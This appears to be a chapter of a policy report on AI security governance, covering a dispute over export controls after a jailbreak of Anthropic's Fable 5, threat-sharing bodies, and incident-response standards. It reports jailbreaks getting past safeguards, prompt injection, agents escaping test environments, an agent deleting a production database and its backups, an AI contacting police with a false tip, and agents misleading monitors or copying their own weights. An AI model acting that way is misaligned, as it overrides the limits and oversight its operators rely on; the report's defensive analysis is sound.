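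Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government, and on Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

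Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the officials' version of events, mostly from unnamed sources. The officials' version conflicts with Anthropic's on nearly every important point.

| Point in dispute | The government's side, as Axios and Fox Business reported it | Anthropic and a source close to it |
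|---|---|---|
| What the bypass exposed | The full cyber abilities of the more powerful model | Minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find |
| What officials asked for | A pause in the release and a serious effort to fix the problem | In the first call, only the withdrawal of Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details |
| How the company reacted | It brushed off the concerns, and said its chief executive was at a retreat and out of reach | It never refused a fix, there was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
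| Whether the response was proportionate | Yes: the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences | No: the same standard would halt nearly all new models from every developer |

The first row matters most and is the easiest to check, by giving other models the same task. Anthropic did this, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, the bypass gave a foreign attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere.

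Anthropic says the safeguards blocked the task because it had set them to be overcautious. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer requests in this margin without giving access to its dangerous abilities. Anthropic had made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and it said Amazon's finding fell within that margin.

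These arguments are persuasive about the particular finding, but they do not fully answer the officials' concern. Someone who has found one way past a safeguard may soon find a more serious one, and on 12 June nobody could rule this out. According to Axios, an official also said the models should stay locked down until the national security agencies had hardened their systems, perhaps a few weeks later. On that view, the comparison with weaker models was irrelevant, and a short delay would have been justified even if a worse jailbreak was unlikely. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the government saw a risk of the models being diverted to foreign military intelligence.

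But the delay also harmed security. The partners who lost access to Mythos 5 had been using it to find and repair vulnerabilities. Freifeld reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. If officials had suspected a more serious weakness than the one in Amazon's report, they could have told Anthropic's security staff in confidence. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

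#### A finding that took the wrong route

Anthropic and CAISI could have examined the report together under an existing agreement. CAISI's testers might have reproduced the result, tried it on other models and told both sides how serious it was. Instead, the dispute went to Lutnick's office within days of the release. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the government had held no interagency review and had not needed one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. That may be legally correct, but it means that no formal procedure required the agencies with the most expertise in cyberattacks to agree on what the finding meant before the government acted on it.

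The legal form of the letter made this possible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog identified it as an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. According to the essay, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model and receives a reply. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) described the step as a significant new application of export controls to advanced AI.

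Hersman compared the episode to a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they played. She blamed a lack of standard processes, complicated law and obstacles to sharing information, and said the government's use of its controls seemed punitive and arbitrary. The officials who spoke to Fox Business blamed Anthropic, saying the company could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply. Several sources said the government had told the company in advance that this release would be the first test case for the new order.

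#### The fix and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier. By the company's own figures, it blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. He wrote in his letter that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). Controls remained on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5 for all other organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In a statement,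 Lutnick referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The outcome fits both accounts. Officials could argue that Anthropic built a stronger safeguard only after they intervened, while Anthropic could point out that the government lifted the controls within three weeks, after a change aimed at one narrow technique. An independent assessment of Amazon's finding, made on 12 June and shown to both parties, would have settled much of the argument.

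Part of the difficulty was that the industry had no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposed four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
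- **Discoverability:** how easily others can find or obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion and low on the second. The scale would have shown that the two sides disagreed about something measurable. However, it does not specify how high a score must be before a government may withdraw a model, and the companies drafting the scale have an interest in a high threshold. It also measures a jailbreak that someone has already found, so it would not have resolved the officials' worry about the next one.

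Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its engineers would work beside the government's evaluators during tests. It would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards independently. For outside researchers, it opened a programme for submitting possible jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor the main submission channels day and night. This would have given the university researcher in the pump controller case a better place to send the message that went unread in a general inbox. These are the company's own commitments, and Anthropic also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out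 in law.

### What changed after June

OpenAI was affected as well as Anthropic. Officials asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW, and Axios reported that OpenAI considered the government's reviews of its model unsustainable. The voluntary framework that the June order called for might have replaced these ad hoc arrangements with known rules. According to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the White House completed the framework by the deadline at the start of August.

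But the White House did not publish the framework. It was still unreleased on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has access to the text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to Britain's institute, which depends on such access and took part in the tests of 2025 and of Fable 5. There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on it, or an attacker could learn what officials fear most. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on who may test a model, for how long, and what happens when the testers find something.

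On 29 September, six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemistry during training and deployment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord covers more kinds of danger than the June order's benchmark. It also routes findings differently. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that an external auditor examines the controls and an independent committee of the company's board evaluates the auditor's reports. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, welcomed the approach and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises.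 But it criticised the accord for leaving companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene, the issue Anthropic and the Commerce Department had fought over in June.

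## How warnings about threats and vulnerabilities are exchanged

American banks, power companies, hospitals and waterworks warn one another about hackers through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* describes an ISAC as a hub through which the owners and operators in one sector exchange data. Most American plans for exchanging warnings about AI copy this model or try to improve on it.

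### How an ISAC handles a warning

Suppose a bank finds a malicious program on an employee's computer. The program arrived with a fake invoice and sends stolen passwords to a server abroad. An ISAC would typically handle the case in four steps:

1. The bank submits *indicators*, technical traces that other companies can search for. Here they would be the server's address and a digital fingerprint of the program.
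2. Analysts check the indicators and compare them with reports from other members. If the address belongs to a large cloud service, for example, members who blocked it would also cut themselves off from thousands of harmless websites.
3. The analysts remove details that identify the bank or its customers, and add a label that limits who may see the warning. Under the widely used Traffic Light Protocol, red means only the people who receive it directly, amber their organisations and (unless the label says otherwise) their clients, green the wider community, and clear anyone.
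4. Other members search their own systems for the indicators, block the server and report what they find.

The bank gains little from its own report. It takes part because it expects warnings from others in return, and because the ISAC hides its name from customers and competitors. But analysts can remove too much detail. If they leave out which payroll software the attackers exploited, other members cannot tell whether they are exposed.

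### What a warning about AI has to contain

A weakness in an AI model is harder to describe than a server's address, which a company can look up in its records. The recipient of a warning needs to know which version of the model was affected and what instructions and tools it had, because a jailbreak that works on one version may fail on the next. The recipient also needs the prompts and their success rate. The attack on ChatGPT Agent that CAISI reported to OpenAI in 2025, for example, worked about half the time, so a developer who tried it once could have wrongly concluded that its own product was safe.

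The warning should also identify which safeguard failed, because different teams would repair each one. The model may not have learned to refuse the request, a classifier may have missed it, or nobody may have noticed that one customer was sending hundreds of similar requests. A warning about a dangerous capability has to describe what the model can do and how much that would help an attacker. A water company needs to know, for example, that the model writes working attack code for a particular make of pump controller in three of ten attempts, because "good at hacking" is too vague to show which equipment to protect.

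These details make AI warnings riskier to share than ordinary ones. Few people could do harm with the address of a criminal's server, but anyone who receives a working jailbreak can use it. A sensible centre would therefore send the full prompt to developers and only a description to everyone else. A capability warning also differs because it may come before any attack. The water company would then have no traces to search for and could only check whether it owns the controller.

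### CISA's playbook

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. The playbook is mainly for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA programme that plans defences with companies and foreign governments. CISA says it explains how partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protects that information, and what the agency does after receiving it.

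A partner sends a description of the problem and the affected AI system, with technical evidence and a handling label. CISA checks the report, compares it with other information, and can then notify other potential victims or publish advice. The main legal protections come from the 2015 Act, which covers indicators of cyber threats and measures to defend against them. It is less clear that the Act covers a dangerous capability that a developer discovers in testing.

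CISA based the playbook on two tabletop exercises. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes the first, a four-hour exercise held in June 2024 at a Microsoft site in Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies worked through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI system, looking for opportunities to share information and for weaknesses in their response plans. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, the exercise was also meant to assess how well government, industry and international participants could work together. The second exercise, in September 2024, simulated an incident in the financial sector.

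The first exercise dealt with events that threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or its data and disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. This is close to the usual definition of a cybersecurity incident. It covers an attack that corrupts a bank's fraud detection model, but not a case where a customer persuades a chatbot to help with a biological weapon while the chatbot otherwise runs normally. The exercise therefore tested only part of what an AI warning system would have to handle.

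CISA may also lack the staff to handle many reports. In February 2026, the agency was working with its parent department to refill what Cybersecurity Dive called its "depleted ranks".

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry non-profit, signed an agreement to exchange information in three categories.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What another developer could do with the information |
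|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, and data poisoning (corrupting the material from which a model learns) | Try the attack on its own model and repair the safeguard |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical indicators | Search its own accounts and networks for them |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and a model's ability to act autonomously | Test its own model for the capability before release |

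Only member firms may take part in the agreement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers only major risks to national security and public safety, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It presumably would not cover a chatbot that gives bad tax advice.

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Antitrust law was one difficulty, because the members are competitors. Before the agreement, the Forum tried a simpler arrangement, helping to notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models.

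The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes in biology or cybersecurity. Members have since used the Forum to discuss unauthorised distillation. The update credits the exchange with helping firms improve their security, but it does not give the number of warnings or an example of a repair that followed from one.

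The Forum's founding mandate covers governments and civil society, but this agreement does not. A developer can still brief an agency on a new capability, a threat or early test results. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) described such briefings as informal and shaped by mutual agreement. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and to build channels to governments and others "as needed". In the pump controller case, every member developer could learn of the university researcher's jailbreak once somebody read the email, but the water company would hear nothing through the Forum.

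### Two bodies called AI-ISAC

The government's AI-ISAC is supposed to reach companies like that one, but six months after the AI Action Plan called for it, the centre was still at the planning stage. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, who then led CISA's cybersecurity division, said a draft memo with several options for the centre's design was still circulating within the government, and he had no timetable. The government appears not to have launched the centre by mid-November 2026.

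Andersen said he was taking time because he wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating what private groups already did. He also worried that companies would later set up a parallel group if the government got the design wrong.

A private organisation was already using the name AI-ISAC. In its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), it advertised a launch webinar for 23 October 2025, with former Homeland Security officials among the speakers. It promised to monitor physical, cyber and AI threats from the seabed to space and to provide round-the-clock tools for responding to them. This organisation is not the centre that the Action Plan ordered, so a hospital that wants to report a problem to "the AI-ISAC" could easily contact the private body and believe it had told the government.

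#### Is a new centre necessary?

The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, sees no need for a separate ISAC for AI. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools an attacker may use, and that nobody has created separate ISACs for phishing or custom-made malware. It says members need someone to look at all their threats together and tell them which to deal with first. It also argues that the existing centres know their sectors, already exchange warnings about AI with each other, and have trusted procedures for receiving sensitive intelligence, and that nothing now prevents the government from sharing any information it has about AI threats.

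The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and government attention. But the argument about existing procedures is strong. A water company is more likely to read a message from a centre it has dealt with for years than one from an unfamiliar AI body, and the people who write that message should understand the equipment water companies use.

The argument is weaker when the flaw is in the AI model itself. Someone has to collect reports of jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities from developers and work out what they mean for hospitals, banks and waterworks. Supporters of a new centre can also point out that the same model may serve all these sectors. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector. It expected the centre to help AI companies exchange threat information and brief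 the government, which could then alert other businesses. Nextgov saw value in a formal channel for quickly sharing intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports.

In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) described a report that called on the government to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. The designation would give AI companies access to a range of federal services and resources, and make clear which agency they should call.

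The two positions can be combined. A small AI centre could take reports from developers, test them and pass them to the existing ISACs, which would decide how to warn their members. Existing centres can also work with developers directly. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments, but it is meant to help those governments use AI for defence, and the exchange of warnings is at most a side benefit.

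#### Other forums

For more than a year, officials also lacked a formal framework for meeting infrastructure companies about cybersecurity. The Department of Homeland Security presented a new one, ANCHOR-CI, on 1 July 2026, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). Andersen had said in February that the replacement would allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables, and include operators who had no clear place in the old framework. AI would be a natural topic for such a group.

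On 12 November, members of the White House's AI task force discussed how to encourage critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But CISA, which works with those sectors every day, was not on the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result.

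### A fusion centre for secret intelligence

ISACs mainly exchange what their members have noticed themselves. Hersman's article proposes an AI threat fusion centre, an office where analysts from several organisations would combine their information, to address the gap between what developers know about their models and what intelligence agencies keep secret about hostile groups.

Hersman is most concerned about biology. Cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and companies already have ways to exchange unclassified warnings about them. Biological attacks are rare, so defenders have few cases to learn from, and the relevant intelligence is especially sensitive. The models are also improving. Hersman cites a benchmark on which models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in 2025, but acknowledges that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

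The centre could have made a difference in the pump controller case. A developer's employee with a security clearance would have learned that a foreign group was collecting manuals for that controller, and would have treated the testers' "minor" finding as urgent. Officials might also achieve this without sharing the secret, by asking the developer to test its model against fifty makes of controller, with the important one hidden in the list.

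Classified sharing has drawbacks, however. An engineer with a clearance may not be able to tell uncleared colleagues why their work is urgent. Foreign employees, small developers and most water companies would probably be left out. Officials might also be tempted to use the channel to ask for customers' conversations that they would otherwise need a court order to see, so Congress would have to limit what they may request.

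Trust is another obstacle. Hersman thinks it was low after the dispute over Fable 5, and a fusion centre would need companies and agencies to show each other their most sensitive information. She still wants to build the relationships now, because there will be no time to do so in a crisis. There is a fairly strong case for starting with a small group working on biology, since cybersecurity already has several channels and would gain less from another.

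### Gold Eagle

One new channel is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI systems find, which the executive order of June 2026 required the Treasury to form within 30 days. The White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July and said it was already taking in and ranking reports. It brings together AI developers and providers of essential services, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks, to share information about these flaws and avoid duplicating each other's work, according to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

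The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run the clearinghouse. In August, CISA and the Treasury launched software to do the initial sorting, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. It helps check whether a submitted flaw found with AI is genuine and whether someone else has already reported it. A suitable report then opens a case in VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where CISA coordinates private disclosure to the maker of the affected software.

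Gold Eagle does not replace the older channels. CISA wants people who find flaws by traditional means to keep using VINCE directly, and a company under attack should report through the existing incident channels, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* points out. In the pump controller case, Gold Eagle would handle only the flaw in the controller's own software. It would be the wrong place to report the jailbreak, which is a weakness in an AI model's safeguards, or the model's ability to write attack code, which is a capability.

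Participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse cannot order a company to fix anything. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not specified at launch who would manage the clearinghouse's daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was based in the Treasury, with support from the other agencies. The Treasury's public statements suggested an early focus on banks, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

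The White House also declined to name the participants. Its written statement referred to "open-source software partners", while the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told reporters that the arrangement included developers of open-source AI models. These groups face different problems, since a software partner may be a few volunteers who maintain a small program that many banks use, while a model developer may be a company like Meta or Nvidia. Until the government publishes a list, a hospital cannot tell whether the makers of its software are taking part.

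### More flaws than people can fix

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse exists because AI models find vulnerabilities faster than people can repair them. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) cites a senior official who said the new models find flaws on a scale the government has not seen before. The clearinghouse is meant to keep teams from duplicating scans and repairs, and to have engineers from government and industry decide what to repair first.

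Suppose a software project receives 100 vulnerability reports a week from AI tools, and its maintainers can repair ten flaws a week. If Gold Eagle finds that 40 of the reports are duplicates and 30 are mistaken, 30 real flaws remain, and the backlog still grows by 20 a week. Ranking the flaws ensures that the maintainers repair the worst ones first, but repairing more would require more engineers or tools that write reliable repairs.

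The shortage is most serious in open-source software, which is used almost everywhere but often depends on volunteers who lack the time and money to secure it. Gold recalls that a bug in such software left hundreds of millions of devices vulnerable in 2021. Private projects are now using AI to repair flaws too. The Linux Foundation is working with companies to secure critical open-source programs, and commercial tools propose fixes for the flaws they find. A person usually still has to check that a fix does not break something else, which may take longer than writing the fix.

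Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called in August for "ruthless prioritization". CISA has told federal civilian agencies to rank repairs by demonstrated risk and by whether attackers can exploit the flaw, and it recommends automating the ranking where possible. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. Their assessment seems fair, because the clearinghouse cannot compel repairs and nobody has announced a large budget for them.

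A growing list of unrepaired flaws is also dangerous in itself, because a foreign intelligence service that stole it would have a catalogue of ways into American software, already checked and ranked by severity. How Gold Eagle protects its data is therefore as important as how quickly it sorts reports.

Once a repair is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, so customers who install the update late are more exposed than before. Early access to new models helps a large bank with its own security staff make repairs first. But the water company in the pump controller case cannot replace its forty controllers before spring, so the warning it receives should include temporary measures, such as disconnecting the controllers from the internet and watching them for unusual commands.

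## How AI incident response is written into standards

A company that is attacked, or whose AI agent attacks someone else, has to decide quickly who may shut systems down, which records to keep, whom to tell and when it is safe to restart. NIST's Special Publication 800-61 (SP 800-61), the guide that the May workshop examined, offers general guidance on these decisions. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover AI agents that exceed their limits.

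### The ordinary response cycle

*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance on incident response back to 1991. The 2012 edition of SP 800-61 described a loop of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this model suited a time when incidents were fairly rare and responders usually finished within a day or two. Incidents now happen often, and recovery can take weeks or months.

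The third revision, which NIST (2025) announced on 3 April 2025, therefore treats incident response as part of an organisation's everyday security work. It uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide to managing cybersecurity risks. The table applies them to a hospital that faces ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment.

| Function | Meaning | What the hospital might do |
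|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy, roles and authority | Decide who may switch off the patient records system |
| Identify | Understand the risks and learn from experience | List the systems that the wards cannot do without |
| Protect | Use safeguards | Keep backups and test them |
| Detect | Find and analyse possible attacks | Notice that a program is encrypting files |
| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Disconnect infected machines, trace the intruder's way in, notify patients |
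| Recover | Restore what the incident affected | Check the backups, restore the records, watch for the intruder's return |

Nelson and colleagues no longer explain how to carry out each step, because the details change too often and vary too much for a single publication to cover. They list the results an organisation should achieve and rank them by their importance to incident response. This makes the guide easier to extend to AI, since an instruction to find the root cause applies to a model as much as to a server. But the guide will not teach responders how to investigate a model if they have never done it.

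The guide takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal law. An event counts if it endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system "without lawful authority", or if it breaks, or threatens to break, the law or the organisation's security or acceptable use policies. All seven examples in the guide involve an attacker.

### Where AI strains the cycle

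Even Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services, who defended the existing incident response cycle at the workshop, wrote in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that each phase needs rethinking for AI. An agent can also do serious damage without anyone breaking in, so the difficulties go beyond new kinds of target.

In May 2026 an AI agent at PocketOS, which provides software for automotive businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task. It responded by deleting a production database and its backups, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

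PocketOS lost access to its data, as it might have in a cyberattack, but the agent was using permissions the company had given it. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that the existing definition does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute. The part of the definition about policy violations applies only if the agent broke a policy the organisation already had, and a company that never thought to forbid an agent from deleting everything may not have such a policy.

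Evidence is also harder to find. In an ordinary intrusion, responders look at network traffic, logins and activity on individual computers. ExecutiveGov noted in its account of NIST's workshop report that these records may not reveal a prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A supplier may hold the records that would reveal it. Running the same prompt again may not help either, because a model can give different answers under similar conditions.

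Nelson and colleagues already recommend that contracts define what a service provider must do in an incident. The response framework of the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, aligns with the third revision of SP 800-61 and addresses how AI providers and their customers divide responsibilities. The two sides can negotiate this division most easily before an incident, when neither has a reason to blame the other.

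Participants in the May workshop also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, MeriTalk reported. SP 800-61 already suggests automating some containment, such as isolating an infected computer. Automating containment is easier with a known malicious program than with an agent, because software that monitors an agent has to determine whether an unusual step is misbehaviour or a clever way of doing the task. If the software stops too many harmless runs, engineers will be tempted to switch it off.

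The last difficulty is repair. Responders usually restore systems from clean backups, install patches and replace damaged files. But an earlier copy of a model may have the same tendency to ignore its limits, and developers cannot trace that tendency to a particular number in the weights as a programmer can often trace a bug to a line of code. Retraining takes time and can change the model's behaviour in other ways. A developer may therefore have to tighten the agent's permissions and monitoring long before it can correct the model.

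These problems do not justify new rules for every incident that involves AI. Nelson points out that AI can be the target of an attack, a means of deception or a tool that lets attackers or defenders do more. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a more convincing phishing email, the victim still has to reset passwords and look for the intruder. Nelson asked the workshop which actual incidents would justify new guidance. Over the following summer, several frontier developers reported that their agents had escaped from test environments.

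### The key practices of October 2026

CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* on 16 October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices form five stages. Frances Green, a lawyer on a task force of NIST's AI Consortium, summarised the practices in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples of what the agencies recommend |
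|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organisational readiness | Give agents only the access they need, hold drills, assess risks before starting |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Checks on the monitors | Define what each agent may do, keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserve the weights and records, stop the agents involved |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Test the strengthened controls before restarting |
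| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Notify organisations whose systems the agent broke into |

The practices build on SP 800-61 and on CAISI's experience of testing advanced models securely, according to ExecutiveGov. They differ from ordinary security advice in treating the operator's own tool as a possible intruder. Operators should expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses, and should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the system that monitors it. This is a realistic concern when the monitor is itself a language model, because the agent's text might mislead it.

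Operators can place "canaries" in an environment to reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits. A canary might be a password file that no task requires, so any attempt to use the password is a warning. The agencies also recommend having people and AI systems attack the controls before an operator relies on them. But according to The Vanguard USA, they say operators should use AI for such tests only where actions outside the task could not harm critical systems.

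#### The definitions

A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise limits set by the operator. The limits may be policies, controls or security measures, and they must be meant to define the task or preserve human oversight. They can be implicit. For example, an operator who asks an agent to tidy a folder does not have to add that it must not transfer money.

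A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Suppose an agent being tested finds a working password for an outside server and tries to log in, and a network filter blocks the attempt. Nothing outside the test changes, but the operator learns what the agent will attempt and that a single filter stopped it.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in a conventional cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. The agencies' examples of control incidents include moving physical machinery without authorisation, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. The false homicide tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police appears to be a case of contacting outsiders, although no one broke into a computer.

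The terms "significant" and "implicit" require judgement, so two developers could count the same event differently. A public collection of anonymised borderline cases would help make their counts comparable.

#### Actions caused by an adversary

The agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hijacks an agent with a prompt injection, the agent's actions therefore count as instructed, even though the operator never wanted them. The same applies if somebody has hidden a backdoor (a secret trigger for harmful behaviour) in the model.

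The wording is odd, but the distinction is useful because the two kinds of failure need different fixes. After a hijacking, investigators look for the attacker and close the route by which the instructions reached the agent. If the agent strayed from its task on its own, they have to examine its training, the design of the test and the operator's controls.

Responders may not know the cause when they have to act. An engineer who sees an agent sending files to an unknown server cannot tell from this alone whether the agent is obeying an outsider. Responders must stop the agent and save the records in either case, so classification can wait. Some incidents will also fall into both categories. For example, an attacker might use hidden text to ask an agent for one file, and the agent might break into a second computer on its own initiative to get it.

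A company might also be tempted to blame an unknown attacker, because a hijacked agent is less embarrassing than one that misbehaved on its own. But the event would then count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which may carry legal reporting duties that a control incident does not.

### Four cases under the definitions

Raunak and Cihon use the older terms "AI under attack" and "AI-induced incidents", and NIST kept their division of AI incidents for its plans. Together with the October definitions, their categories sort four common cases as follows.

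| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? | NIST's category from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment uninstructed | Yes, if it enters another system without authority or breaks a security policy | Yes, if the action is significant | AI-induced |
| An outsider hijacks an agent | Yes | No | AI under attack |
| A spy steals a model's weights | Yes | No | AI under attack |
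| A wrong answer causes harm | Usually not | Usually not | AI-induced |

The agencies wrote the practices for cases in which an agent leaves its test environment. If the agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the event is a control incident for the developer and an ordinary intrusion for the hospital. If the developer's controls stop the agent at the last moment, the event is a near-miss.

Errors by the operator can make even this case hard to classify. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures for its incidents, according to TechRadar. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. If an operator tells an agent to attack every machine it can reach, and one of them is a real company's server, the attack is arguably instructed. That is harder to argue if the agent identifies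 the server as real and continues the attack.

If a spy steals a model's weights, the theft is classed as a cybersecurity incident because no agent has exceeded its limits. That classification would change if an agent copied its own weights to an outside server without being asked. The agencies tell operators to watch especially closely the channels through which this could happen.

The October practices give the least attention to wrong answers. For example, a hospital's chatbot might tell a nurse to give ten times the correct dose of a drug, even though nobody had attacked it and it was doing its assigned task. Raunak and Cihon classify such errors as malfunctions, but they suggested that guidance on AI-induced incidents might be limited to harms such as those to national security and public safety. That limit could exclude a mistake affecting one patient.

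### From the alarm to the restart

#### Evidence

The agencies want developers to preserve the evidence needed to investigate the incident, including the weights, earlier copies saved during training, the test environment and the logs. The records should include actions the controls rejected, because failed attempts may show what the agent was trying to do. Logs should have reliable timestamps, resist tampering and allow investigators to reconstruct each step, including the agent's written reasoning.

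That reasoning can suggest a motive, but it is weaker evidence than a record of what the agent did, because a model's explanation may be incomplete or wrong. The agencies recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. A closely related model may share the faults of the one under investigation.

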